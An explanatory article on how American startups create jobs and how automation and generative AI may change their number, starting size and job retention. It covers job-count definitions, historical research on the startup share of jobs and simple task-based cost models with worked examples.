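# Automation, AI and job creation by startups

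## What is a startup, and how are the jobs it creates counted?

A startup is a newly founded business. In the United States, startups have long supplied a large share of new jobs, because each year's new firms hire people while older firms, taken together, often lose jobs. Automation, the use of machines or software for work that people used to do, could raise or lower that share. A founder who uses artificial intelligence (AI) for coding, bookkeeping or customer support may never hire anyone to do that work. But the same tools make a business cheaper to start, so more people may start one. The question has become pressing since 2022, when generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) reached the general public, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a startup and as a job. Most of the evidence is American, and so are the definitions below.

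### Startups, small businesses and the self-employed

A startup is a young business, and most statistics set the maximum age somewhere between one and five years. A small business can be any age. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, defines it as a firm with fewer than 500 employees, which covers 36.2 million American firms and leaves 21,041 large ones. Small businesses therefore include a family bakery in its fortieth year, which is not a startup, but exclude a two-year-old startup with 600 staff. This makes the office's finding that small businesses have created 61% of net new jobs since 1995 a poor guide to how many jobs startups created.

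About 82% of those 36.2 million firms are nonemployer firms, which have no one on the payroll. The rest are employer firms, which have at least one person on the payroll. Most nonemployers are self-employed people, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025), and the business need not be their main source of income. In most industries a firm needs only $1,000 of receipts in a year to be included, so someone who drives a taxi at weekends can be counted as a business.

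*The Promise and Peril of Entrepreneurship* (Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues, 2022) linked tax records for every business founded in the United States from 1995 to 2011 and found that 89% had no employees in the year they started. Of the startups that had employees seven years later, 19% had started with none. Statistics that cover only employer firms date such a business from its first hire, so a firm founded in 2001 and run by its founder alone until 2004 is counted as a startup of 2004.

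Venture-backed companies, which the word "startup" usually brings to mind, are a small fraction of firms. Venture capitalists give a company money and advice in return for shares, which they hope to sell at a profit when the company lists on the stock market or another business buys it. *Technifying Ventures* (Ando, Dinlersoz and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys for 2018 to 2022 to estimate that firms that had raised venture capital made up 0.64% of employer firms and 13.26% of employment. Those figures include companies that grew large long ago, so they are not the share of jobs at venture-backed startups. Because venture-backed companies are so unusual, a finding about them may not hold for a new restaurant or plumbing business.

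The counts also depend on whether the data track establishments or firms. An establishment is usually a single place of business, such as a shop or factory. A firm is the legal business that owns it, and may own hundreds of establishments. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* explains that when a chain store opens a branch, establishment data show an opening and firm data show an expansion. Counting every new establishment as a startup therefore overstates the number of startups.

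### Gross and net job creation

Gross job creation is the sum of all jobs added at businesses that opened or grew. Gross job destruction is the sum of all jobs lost at businesses that shrank or closed. Net job creation is the first sum minus the second. Take an economy of five firms, each with one establishment, and count their employees in March of two successive years:

| Firm | Age at second count | Employees, first March | Employees, second March | Change |
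|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 1 year | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| B | 2 years | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| C | 20 years | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| D | 30 years | 80 | 71 | −9 |
| E | Closed in its 3rd year | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Gross creation is 15 jobs, gross destruction is 13, and net creation is 2, which matches the rise in total employment from 194 to 196. The net figure is much smaller than either gross figure, as it is in the real economy. For the last quarter of 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reported private-sector gains of 7.8 million jobs and losses of 7.2 million, for a net gain of 593,000.

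The number of jobs credited to startups depends on the age cutoff. If only Firm A counts as a startup, startups added six jobs and the other four firms together lost four. If every firm under five years old counts, then A, B and E together added seven jobs and the two older firms lost five.

Firm A also had an advantage that has nothing to do with how well it was doing. It had no employees at the first count, so it had none to lose. If it closes in the autumn, its six jobs will appear in the following year's figures as a loss among one-year-old firms. A business that opens in April and closes in February never appears in the annual figures at all. The standard growth rate, set out in the U.S. Census Bureau's *BDS Methodology*, makes the point neatly. It divides the change in employment by the average of the two counts:

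growth rate = (employees now − employees a year ago) ÷ ½ × (employees now + employees a year ago)

where the ½ belongs to the average in the denominator. For firm B that is 5 ÷ 12.5, or 40%. For firm A it is 6 ÷ 3, or 200%, and it would be 200% whether A had hired six people or six thousand. So when someone reports that brand-new firms added jobs in a given year, part of the result is arithmetic. It is more informative to follow one year's new firms over several years and see how many of the jobs are still there.

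### Where the counts come from

The earliest sign of a new business is an application for an Employer Identification Number, the tax number that an American business needs before it can run a payroll. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* counts these applications each month, with separate series for those that give a date for paying first wages ("planned wages") and those that lead to a first payroll. Few applications lead to a payroll. The bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of November 12, 2026 reported 501,609 applications in October, seasonally adjusted, and the bureau expected 27,867 of them, fewer than 6%, to lead to businesses with a payroll within four quarters.

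The main source on jobs at firms with a payroll is the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics (BDS), which compares employment each March with the previous March and links every establishment to the firm that owns it. A firm has age zero only if all its establishments are new, so a chain store's new branch does not count as a startup. The BDS is published after a long delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its Business Employment Dynamics figures sooner and every quarter, using the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. These figures cover openings, expansions, contractions and closings, mostly at the level of the establishment, and leave out the self-employed.

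None of these sources shows what the employees do, so researchers use online work profiles. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) matched startups from Crunchbase, a commercial database of innovative companies, to LinkedIn users who named them as their current employer. Such profiles give job titles and career histories, but only for people who keep a profile.

### Robots, AI and exposure

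Robots take over physical tasks, such as lifting and stacking hot metal parts, which General Motors' first industrial robotic arm did from around 1960. Generative AI takes over tasks done with words, images and code, which in a new firm include prototyping, programming, marketing and customer support. Bena and colleagues distinguish AI-enabled startups, which use generative AI in their own operations, from AI-native ones, whose product depends on it. For example, a travel agency that answers its email with a chatbot is AI-enabled, while the company that sells the chatbot is AI-native.

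Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine seldom takes over a whole job at once. Displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that people did, and reinstatement occurs when new tasks for people appear. Suppose an online shop uses a chatbot to answer routine customer queries. It needs fewer support staff, which is displacement, but it may need someone to check the chatbot's answers and deal with angry customers, which is reinstatement. If the savings also let the shop cut its prices and sell more, it will need more people to pack boxes. Economists call this extra hiring the scale effect.

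Researchers can rarely observe which firms use AI for which tasks, so many measure AI exposure instead, which is the share of tasks in a job, firm or industry that AI could do or that people already use it for. Bena and colleagues started with December 2024 data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tallies what people ask the AI model Claude to do. They combined scores for about 19,000 tasks into scores for 923 occupations, then averaged the occupation scores in each industry, weighting each occupation by its share of the industry's jobs. If programmers scored 10 and sales staff scored 2, an industry made up of equal numbers of both would score 6.

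The Claude-based measure, which tallies what people actually asked for, and indices based on judgments of what AI can do rank industries in a mostly similar order. Across 183 industries, the measure's rank correlations with two widely used alternatives were 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

A law firm is highly exposed to AI even if nobody in it has ever used a chatbot, so exposure doesn't measure adoption. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that only 7.6% of American businesses used AI between September 2024 and August 2025, with 8.2% among those with fewer than five employees and 11.4% among those with more than 250. These figures are over a year old, but they show roughly how much exposure and adoption can differ. If hiring falls in exposed industries, an exposure index can't show whether the firms that use AI account for all of the fall or whether firms that don't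 use it are losing customers to those that do.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed industries

Much of the research on AI and startups uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. Figures from Gallacher (2026), *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, give a simple example. Between October 2022, the last month before ChatGPT's release, and March 2026, monthly business applications rose by 45.8% in professional services, which are highly exposed to AI, and by 7.1% in construction, which is not. The difference is 38.7 percentage points.

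That number measures the effect of AI only if the two industries would have followed parallel trends without it. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand, and they did not always do so. When Gallacher divided the economy into finer industries, applications in the exposed ones had already grown faster during the pandemic, probably because office-type work gained from the shift to working from home.

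A more basic limit applies to almost every finding about AI and startup jobs. The method measures a gap between groups, not a national total, so it misses anything that moves all industries alike, including any effect of AI that they all share. Gallacher's results for applications with planned wages illustrate this. Across 19 sectors, each additional point on the exposure index went with a change in applications about 11 percentage points more favorable. But the fitted line implies a fall of roughly 28% for a sector with a score of zero, and a fall of about 5% even for finance, the most exposed sector, with a score of about 2. Applications from would-be employers tended to fall less in the more exposed sectors, but a reader who saw only the positive coefficient might well conclude that AI had raised the number of founders planning to hire.

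### Three factors behind the total

To get from such comparisons to a number of jobs, it helps to split the total into parts:

jobs from startups = number of new firms × average starting size × share of those jobs kept or added as the firms age

Fairlie and colleagues found that an average of 4.1 million businesses started each year in the period they studied. For every business started, there were 0.74 jobs after one year and 0.63 after five years, or 85% of the first figure. On average, each year's startups therefore accounted for about 2.6 million jobs after five years.

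Only 33% of the businesses were still operating after five years, so the 85% is not a survival rate. The survivors had 1.9 employees on average by then, or about 0.63 per original business, so their growth nearly made up for the jobs lost to closures. In an industry where survivors grow faster, the last factor can exceed one.

The first two factors also have to use the same definition of a startup. The 0.74 figure covers every new business, including people working alone. It rises to 2.56 if sole proprietors without an Employer Identification Number are excluded, and to about six if only new employer firms are counted. Federal agencies have usually quoted the last figure. Mixing definitions by multiplying six by 4.1 million would give about 25 million new jobs a year, which is far too high, but smaller errors of this kind are easy to make.

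AI can separately affect the number of startups, their starting size and the share of their jobs that last. Lower starting costs may increase the number of firms, unless established companies with more data and computing power keep newcomers out. Starting size falls if founders use AI in place of their first hires. The share of jobs kept could rise or fall, because cheaper operations may help a firm survive its early years but may also let it grow without hiring. These factors multiply, so 25% more firms with 20% fewer employees each would leave the number of starting jobs unchanged. If the share of jobs kept after five years then fell from 85% to 75%, that year's startups would have about 12% fewer jobs at that point than earlier startups did.

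## How many jobs did startups create before generative AI?

Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2014) calculated in *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* that new American firms with a payroll created an average of 2.9 million jobs a year between 1980 and 2010. The private sector added only 1.4 million jobs a year on net, so firms at least a year old lost a net total of about 1.5 million a year. These figures are behind the common claim that startups create all of America's net new jobs. The claim is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't mean that older firms weren't hiring or that the country would have had no job growth without startups. The new shops, offices and factories that existing firms opened created about as many jobs each year as new firms did.

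### Young firms rather than small ones

American politicians have usually credited small businesses with creating jobs. Studies that Birch began publishing in 1979 supported this idea. They grouped firms by their size at the start of a period and measured how much each group grew. This method is subject to regression to the mean. A shop that normally has ten employees might have only four in March because several have just quit. If it is back to ten a year later, it counts as a tiny firm that more than doubled in size. A shop that happened to be overstaffed in March counts as a larger firm that shrank. Small firms will therefore look like fast growers even if nothing has really changed.

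The older data also had little or no information on the age of firms. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2011) filled that gap in *Who Creates Jobs?* with the Longitudinal Business Database, the Census Bureau records behind the BDS, which cover every private nonfarm establishment with at least one employee since 1976. They studied 1992 to 2005 because by 1992 they could tell the exact age of any firm up to 15 years old. Their sample had more than 70 million observations, each of one firm in one year. They estimated average growth rates for each class of size and age, giving more weight to firms with more employees and allowing for differences between industries and years.

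When Haltiwanger and colleagues sorted firms by starting size and ignored age, they found that employment at the smallest firms grew 18.9 percentage points a year faster than at firms with 10,000 or more employees. The advantage was 6.2 points for firms with five to nine employees and 1.9 points for those with 20 to 49. It shrank considerably when they sorted firms by average size over the two years, which reduces regression to the mean, and disappeared once they accounted for age. Most new firms are small, so comparing firms by size alone makes growth that comes from being new look like an effect of being small. With age accounted for, firms with 5 to 499 employees grew more slowly than the largest firms when sorted by starting size. When firms were sorted by average size, growth rose with size up to about 500 employees. The absence of a small-firm advantage after accounting for age remained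 the main finding when the study was published in a journal in 2013.

Decker and colleagues report that, among firms with five to nine employees that stayed open, those one or two years old grew by 9.0% a year, while those aged 16 or more shrank by 1.7%. A policy that subsidizes every business below a certain size will mostly reach the older, shrinking firms.

Young firms add nearly all of their net jobs in the year they are founded. After that, each year's new firms, taken together, usually lose some of the jobs they started with. When Haltiwanger and colleagues excluded brand-new firms but included firms that closed, net growth varied only weakly with firm age.

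### Up or out

Those losses are small because growth at surviving startups replaces many of the jobs lost when others close. Decker and colleagues found that by the fifth year, closures had eliminated half of the jobs that a typical year's startups created, but the survivors had grown enough to keep total employment at about 80% of the original figure. Economists call this pattern "up or out". It appears in every broad sector, although in manufacturing closures peak in the second year rather than the first.

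The median young firm that survived grew little or not at all. Surviving firms one or two years old grew by an average of 11.8% a year, against 0.7% for firms aged 16 or more, but a small number of very fast growers pulled up the young firms' average. Firms of any age that expanded by more than 25% in a year made up about 15% of all firms and accounted for half of gross job creation, and they were disproportionately young. Startups made up under 10% of firms and accounted for about another 20% of gross job creation. More than 90% of startups have fewer than 20 employees, but among young survivors, firms above that size grew fastest.

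Part of the explanation is that many founders never meant to build a large company. Decker and colleagues use the economist Antoinette Schoar's distinction between subsistence entrepreneurs, who want a living for themselves and perhaps a few relatives, and transformational entrepreneurs, who set out to innovate and grow. Counts of new firms include both. If AI or anything else leads thousands more people to become subsistence entrepreneurs, the startup rate will rise with little effect on jobs five years later. If a new tool let a few of the fastest-growing firms expand with half the usual staff, jobs would fall sharply while the number of startups hardly changed.

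Evidence from poorer countries supports this reading. According to Decker and colleagues, weak emerging economies have plenty of startups, perhaps too many, but most are informal businesses with few or no paid employees, and they rarely grow. Decker and colleagues cite work by Hsieh and Klenow, who found that factories in India and Mexico grew little after opening. So a high startup rate doesn't by itself show that startups are creating lasting jobs. The American percentages in this section, especially the 80%, shouldn't be applied to other countries without local data.

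Estimates of how many jobs last also differ within the United States. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that closures eliminated 40% of the jobs after five years, but that the net loss was 7%, which would leave 93%. Their data stop in 2005, whereas the 2014 study runs to 2011 and so includes the recession of 2007 to 2009, which may account for some of the difference. The 2014 study's lower figure has more support, because a later study of firms born each year from 1978 to 1993 also found that about 80% of the jobs remained, give or take about three points.

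### The computing era

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) look to the spread of computers for clues about AI. They ask whether job growth in those years came from existing firms or new ones. They find that between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year. Firms aged one to five lost 0.44 million a year on net, and older firms lost 0.52 million.

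The averages hide a good deal of variation. In four of the 17 years total private employment fell or barely changed, and separating those years from the rest in Esposito and Zhang's annual figures gives a different picture of older firms:

| Average net change in jobs per year (millions) | New firms | Firms aged 1–5 | Firms aged 6 or more | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years, 1982–1998 | +2.78 | −0.44 | −0.52 | +1.80 |
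| Weak years (1982, 1983, 1991, 1992) | +2.46 | −0.90 | −2.51 | −0.96 |
| The other 13 years | +2.88 | −0.30 | +0.09 | +2.65 |

Outside the weak years, older firms gained about as many jobs as they lost. Their average loss over the whole period comes from two recessions, not from a steady decline as computers spread. Firms aged one to five, by contrast, lost jobs on net in 16 of the 17 years. New firms were the most stable of the three groups, adding 2.27 million jobs even in the worst year.

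Esposito and Zhang also divide firms into two fixed groups, those that first hired before 1978 and those that first hired in 1978 or later. The newer group had 2.55 million employees in 1978 and 45.68 million in 1998, or 42.4% of all private payroll jobs. Over the same period, employment at the older group fell from 67.70 million to 62.01 million. They conclude that new firms add a lasting stock of jobs as well as a yearly inflow.

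### How much of this is arithmetic?

The 42.4% is close to a restatement of the other two numbers. New firms entered over 21 years, from 1978 to 1998. Multiplying 21 by 2.78 million jobs a year and keeping 80% of the result gives about 46.7 million, against the 45.68 million that Esposito and Zhang counted. The older group was also bound to lose share, because no new firm could join it after 1977 and it could keep its job total only if growth at the survivors made up for every closure. An economy with no job growth would show the same shift toward newer firms, provided that new firms kept opening and old ones kept closing. The split measures turnover well, but it doesn't show how much total employment would have grown with fewer startups.

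The yearly figures have a similar weakness, since new firms can only add jobs to the count, while closures and layoffs are subtracted from the existing firms' total. Decker and colleagues, whose research helped establish the importance of startups, call it misleading to say that startups account for all net job creation. Gross job creation in their data averaged 16.3 million jobs a year, more than ten times the net figure, so many different groups of growing firms could each "account for" the whole net gain.

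A harder problem is that some startup jobs replace jobs at competitors. Suppose a café opens with six staff and takes so many customers from the café across the road that the old one closes and lays off six. The statistics credit startups with six new jobs and charge existing firms with six lost ones, though the town has exactly as many café jobs as before. Between 1982 and 1998 the net losses at existing firms came to about 35% of the gains at new ones. It is tempting to treat that as the share of startup jobs that were mere replacements, but the true share could lie on either side of it. Existing firms lost jobs for many reasons besides new competitors, notably recessions. And had fewer startups appeared, existing firms might have grown and hired many of the same people, in which case replacement was more common than the losses suggest. Neither Decker and colleagues nor Esposito and Zhang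 estimate what existing firms would have done without the newcomers. (Esposito and Zhang's comparison of industries by exposure to automation concerns the timing of losses and gains, and doesn't settle this either.)

Replacing old businesses with new ones can still raise productivity. In the manufacturing studies that Decker and colleagues review, new factories were considerably more productive than the ones that closed, and this replacement accounted for about 35% of productivity growth in the industries studied. In retail, most of the growth in output per worker also came from new stores replacing closed ones, but the new stores often belonged to established chains, while most of the stores that closed were family shops. Part of the retail gain therefore came from existing firms expanding, not from startups.

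Haltiwanger and colleagues report that new firms accounted for 2.79% of employment but only 1.72% of payroll, which implies that their jobs paid roughly 60% of the average. The researchers attribute the gap to new firms being small and paying less. The estimate is rough, because some of the gap may come from new firms having paid wages for only part of the year. The payroll data also include firms that open and close between one March and the next, which the annual job counts miss. Removing these firms lowers the payroll share only from 1.72% to 1.64%, so the job counts miss very little.

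The 80% retention figure covers a year's startups as a group, so it doesn't measure job security for individual workers. Someone who takes one of the original jobs has about an even chance of seeing their employer close within five years. Growth at the surviving startups makes up for most of the jobs lost to closures, but the new jobs may be in other towns or require other skills.

### The long decline

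Startups' share of American firms and jobs fell for decades before generative AI. New firms averaged 12.0% of all employer firms per year in the late 1980s and 10.6% just before the 2007–2009 recession, then dropped below 8% during it. Firms up to five years old employed 18.9% of private-sector workers in the late 1980s and 13.4% before the recession, and their share of gross job creation fell from 39% to 33%. Decker and colleagues found the decline in every major sector and all 50 states, though in high-tech industries it began only after 2000. *Declining Business Dynamism*, a later paper by the same team (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2016), also describes the decline as pervasive across industries, regions and firm sizes.

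The average starting size of new firms stayed about the same in Census data but fell in Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Reedy and Litan reported the fall in *Starting Smaller; Staying Smaller* (2011), and the Bureau updated the figures in 2023. The average new establishment had 6.4 employees in mid-1996 and 2.7 in early 2021. Most of that drop came before the end of 2010, when the average was 3.7, and it fell only to 3.4 by the end of 2019.

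Establishments include new branches of existing companies, which may partly explain why the two sources disagree. The difference matters a great deal for judging AI's effect because, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, new businesses shrank by nearly half before generative AI chatbots were available.

The bureau also tracked the establishments that survived. Those born in 1994 had 7.2 employees on average at birth, and those that lasted five years had 13.2. For those born in 2017, the figures were 4.2 and 8.2. The later group started smaller but grew at least as much in proportion, with average size up 95% against 83% for the earlier group, so the bureau's description of this as a failure to add jobs in later years isn't quite right.

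Nobody has fully explained the fall in the startup rate. Shifts in the makeup of the economy explain little of it. The move from manufacturing to services should have raised job creation, because service firms open, close and change size more often. Decker and colleagues found that changes in industry, firm age and firm size together accounted for only 9% of the fall in the rate of job creation between the late 1980s and the mid-2000s. The rest came from changes in behavior among firms of the same industry, age and size.

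Regulation may be one cause of the decline. Rules that make it more expensive to dismiss workers, start a business or grow past a certain size would reduce both hiring and firing. But California and Texas had similarly large declines despite their very different business climates, so state policy can't be the main cause. Decker and colleagues also consider two other explanations: jobs may have come to need more training, which makes firms slower to hire and fire, and information technology may have helped large companies coordinate many locations. The technology explanation has good evidence in retail, where single-location firms' share of sales activity fell from 60% in 1967 to 39% in 1997 as national chains spread. If it holds more widely, earlier automation was already shifting economic activity toward big firms, and AI could do the same.

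Axios' *There may not be enough new jobs to compensate for robots*, written eight years into the recovery from the recession, reported that most people blamed the shortage of new companies on debt and a cautious financial system. Some readers had suggested that the aging population was a cause, but Steve Glickman of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, replied that most founders are between 40 and 55. The article's main concern was that robots would destroy jobs while the country was founding too few companies to replace those jobs. Sree Ramaswamy of the consulting firm McKinsey told Axios that the trend would not end by itself.

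### The surge after 2020

Business applications fell briefly during the pandemic, then reached a record in July 2020. In *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, Decker and Haltiwanger (2024) link the surge to growth in online and high-tech business, the movement of activity from city centers to suburbs, and the wave of people quitting their jobs. Americans filed 5.5 million applications in 2023, another record, according to Fikri and Newman (2024). Applications with features that make hiring likely were 37% above their 2019 level.

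Skeptics objected that the applicants were delivery drivers and other gig workers, who employ nobody, or existing companies collecting extra tax numbers. Decker and Haltiwanger answer both objections with the BDS, which shows a sharp rise in new employer firms even though it leaves out businesses without employees and doesn't treat an old company with a new tax number as a startup.

The number of new employer firms rose less than one would expect from the applications. The National Science Foundation's *Business Dynamics and Investment* reports, from BDS data, 453,027 new employer firms in 2019 and 521,312 in 2022, an increase of 15%. The 2022 total was well above the low of 379,145 in 2010 but below the 541,317 in 2006. Newman and Fikri put the startup rate at 8.9% in 2021, the highest since the recession but still three points below its level in the late 1980s.

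Jobs at new firms rose less than the number of new firms, because the average startup got smaller. Decker and Haltiwanger advise caution in interpreting this decline, since existing firms were shrinking too, so it may not be an early sign of founders managing without staff. In hotels and restaurants, the average new firm had about two fewer employees in 2021 than in 2019, while the average existing firm had over three fewer. By 2022 the size of new firms was recovering, and in high-tech industries it was largely back to its pre-pandemic level.

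The surge then began to slow. Applications from likely employers declined steadily from the fall of 2023, but new establishments kept creating about a million jobs a quarter through the end of that year. Closures also rose, as expected two years after a rush of openings. In high tech, however, new business formation was still strong in the summer of 2024.

### The baseline for judging AI

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the startup rate was high by recent standards and the average new firm was just recovering its former size. The result of comparing startups before and after its release can therefore depend on the base year. The BDS counted 508,777 new employer firms in the year to March 2023, 12% more than in 2019 and 2% fewer than in 2022. Neither difference is evidence that AI encourages or discourages startups, because most of those firms opened before ChatGPT existed.

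For firm size, the late 2010s are a better baseline than the 1990s or 2021, since neither series was moving much then. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, a comparison with the 1990s would make AI look responsible for a decline that was mostly over by 2010. A comparison with 2021 would start from the bottom of the pandemic dip and could hide a real effect. No single year is a good baseline for the number of firms, because the pandemic raised entry and that increase has been fading at different speeds in different industries. High tech is the hardest case because it is among the sectors most exposed to AI, and its surge started more than two years before ChatGPT and lasted longer than the surges in other industries.

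About 80% of startup jobs survive five years. This share is the steadiest part of the baseline, but it also takes the longest to check. The Census Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025) announced the March 2023 figures two and a half years later, and Esposito and Zhang were still using that edition in November 2026. Firms that were new in March 2023 will be counted at five years old in March 2028. If the delay is the same, the results will appear in autumn 2030.

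## How does automation reduce the number of people a young firm needs?

Automation reduces staffing task by task. For each task, a firm can pay a person to do the work, or it can pay for a machine and for someone to check the machine's output. Esposito and Zhang assume that the firm picks the cheaper method, so it automates a task when

cost of the machine + v × wage < wage

where the wage is what the task costs when a person does it, and v is the share of that person's time that checking and correcting still take.

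Suppose an employee earning $30 an hour spends an hour answering a batch of customer emails. An AI tool drafts the same replies for $2, including failed attempts, and the employee needs 12 minutes to check them, which costs $6. The total is $8 instead of $30, so the firm uses the tool. Doubling the checking time would add $6 to the total, three times as much as doubling the tool's price.

It also matters who does the checking. If the firm trusts its employee's replies but wants a lawyer at $150 an hour to check the AI's, those 12 minutes cost $30, the total comes to $32, and the employee keeps the task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper that models the cost of checking separately from the cost of automating, treats the cost of checking as the main limit on automation. Computing power is abundant, but checking needs people with years of experience, whose time is scarce. Checking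 also costs more when errors can stay hidden for a long time. A customer who gets a wrong answer may complain the same day, but a mistake in a startup's share agreements may go unnoticed until someone tries to buy the company.

In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can stay employed even where AI is more productive at every task, because firms compare prices as well as productivity. A person who helps a team work together can also be worth keeping despite being slower than a machine at each task. In the email example, AI is much cheaper than the employee, so coordination is the better reason to expect that a startup will still want people.

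Firms often automate only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the cost of accuracy. A reasonably good system can be cheap, but a nearly perfect one can cost orders of magnitude more, so many firms do best to automate partially and have people handle what the system gets wrong. Applying their model to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, Li and colleagues found that firms acting separately could profitably automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for tasks involving vision.

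That figure rises sharply if one supplier builds a system and rents it to everybody. A factory with three inspectors can afford a subscription to inspection software, even though it can't justify the cost of developing its own. Shared services remove much of the advantage that large firms had in earlier automation. They also weaken the argument that automation will stay partial, because in the model the firms that adopt a shared system usually automate most of the task. Li and colleagues expect the same economics to apply to language models, though their estimates cover only computer vision.

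### From tasks to staff

Esposito and Zhang's model also gives the amount of labor a firm needs for each unit it produces:

labor per unit = 1 − (1 − v) × a

where a is the share of tasks that AI takes over. If AI takes 30% of tasks and checking uses 20% of the time saved, labor per unit falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. A firm with ten employees can now produce the same output with the equivalent of 7.6. It can cut staff, put off its next hire or sell more. To keep all ten fully occupied it has to sell 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32 times as much, an increase of 32%.

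Whether the firm can raise sales by the necessary 32% depends largely on price. Suppose that wages were its only cost and that the AI tools cost 4% of the old wage bill. The firm saves 24% on labor and spends 4% on tools, so its unit cost falls by 20%, and it cuts its price by the same proportion. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is constant, a 20% price cut multiplies sales by (1 ÷ 0.8) raised to the power of the elasticity, so sales rise by 32% if the elasticity is about 1.23.

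Varying only the elasticity shows when employment falls and when it rises:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Employees needed (10 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | 8.5 |
| 1.0 | +25% | 9.5 |
| 1.23 | +32% | 10.0 |
| 2.0 | +56% | 11.9 |

If wages are only half of the firm's costs, the same changes reduce unit cost by 10% rather than 20%, and the elasticity needed to keep employment from falling more than doubles, to 2.6. A firm that keeps its old price gains no sales from its lower costs and needs 7.6 people.

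Nobody has a reliable elasticity for startups in general. Esposito and Zhang's model sets it at 4, which would take the firm in the table to nearly 19 employees, but that figure describes how readily customers switch between competing products. If only one bookkeeping startup cuts its fees, it may well double its clients. If every bookkeeper buys the same software and makes the same cut, none takes clients from the others, and sales grow only as far as businesses want more bookkeeping. One firm's elasticity can therefore be far above 1.23 while its market's is below 1.23. In that case the startup hires, but some of its new jobs replace jobs at rivals.

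### Why young firms differ

A founder can plan a company without the positions that automation makes unnecessary, while an established company that automates has to reorganize its existing staff. Before generative AI reached the public, Chalmers, MacKenzie and Carter (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entrepreneurship*, saw this as an advantage for new ventures because they can design their work around the technology without having to change existing processes.

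Roles in a startup are also loosely defined. The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025) describes product managers at a company called Daydream who now make prototypes themselves. Spataro of Microsoft told the newspaper that AI-native firms tend to hire more generalists, because AI can often handle the narrow tasks that firms used to give to specialists. These are anecdotes, but the logic is sound. If one person already does four jobs, AI can take over parts of each without the firm having to reorganize.

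Small firms have usually been slow to adopt new technology because they lacked capital and had too little output to spread the cost over. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative AI is different because firms can pay for it as they use it and need no data of their own. A startup short of cash then has a strong reason to buy software instead of hiring. If a company with no revenue cuts its annual spending from $1 million to $800,000, $1 million in the bank lasts 15 months instead of 12.

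However, Gupta and colleagues' results fit the cash explanation poorly. They followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, of the kind likely to seek venture capital, and found no clear difference between those that had raised venture money before ChatGPT and those that hadn't. Technical skill mattered much more. Among startups whose tasks were highly exposed to AI, staff cuts were several times larger where the founder had a computer science degree. A startup still needs someone who knows how to fit pay-per-use tools into its work, even if the tools are cheap.

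Esposito and Zhang count the founder's own time separately from hired hours, because founders often work without a wage and their hours don't appear on the payroll. If the founder does all the checking in the worked example, paid labor per unit falls to 0.70 rather than 0.76, and output has to rise by 43% rather than 32% to keep paid employment level. A founder with no cash may prefer AI even when it saves no time, because an hour spent on the accounts with a chatbot costs the company almost nothing, while an hour of a bookkeeper's time costs money the company may not have.

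### Putting off the first specialist

A firm that replaces an employee with AI may have to pay severance, and it loses what the person knew. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation of a labor market with AI workers, includes this as a firing cost. A firm in the simulation dismisses someone only if 12 periods of savings exceed that cost:

(wage − cost of AI) × 12 > firing cost

The main version sets the firing cost at 2.0. If AI would save 0.15 per period, the total saving is 1.8, which is less than the firing cost, so the firm keeps the employee. A firm that hasn't filled the position has no firing cost to recover, so the same saving is enough for it to choose AI. Employers can therefore stop hiring for a type of work well before it becomes profitable to dismiss the people already doing it.

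A young firm is often deciding whether to hire its first designer, accountant or support agent. For example, a startup might have 25 hours of design work a week and be about to hire a designer. With the figures from the worked example, AI reduces the work to 19 hours, which the founder and a freelancer can cover. If sales and the design work grow by 4% a month, the workload returns to 25 hours after seven months and the startup hires its designer then. If growth stops after six months, the workload stays below 25 hours and the startup never hires one. The startup has no designer in the third month in either case, so a headcount taken then doesn't show whether the job was postponed or lost.

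Among existing startups, however, Gupta and colleagues found that the more exposed ones lost staff mainly because more people left, while hiring hardly changed. Large public companies adjusted mostly by hiring less. One likely reason for the difference is that the cost of dismissal is low at startups, where contracts are often short and employees expect less security. In the simulation, lowering the firing cost from 2.0 to 0.5 would make the same saving of 0.15 enough to justify a dismissal. These startups also employed about 11 people on average, so many had already made the early hires that a newer company might postpone. The findings don't rule out postponed hires at firms founded since ChatGPT, but they show that AI also affects jobs that startups have already filled.

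### Contractors and bought services

The freelancer in the design example is doing work that might otherwise have gone to an employee. Chalmers and colleagues expected AI to make this arrangement more common, with a small core firm contracting work out to skilled, self-employed specialists. Such a shift reduces the startup's payroll more than it reduces the amount of human work. The specialist may count as a nonemployer business, and if the startup buys a bookkeeping service, the bookkeeper is on another firm's payroll.

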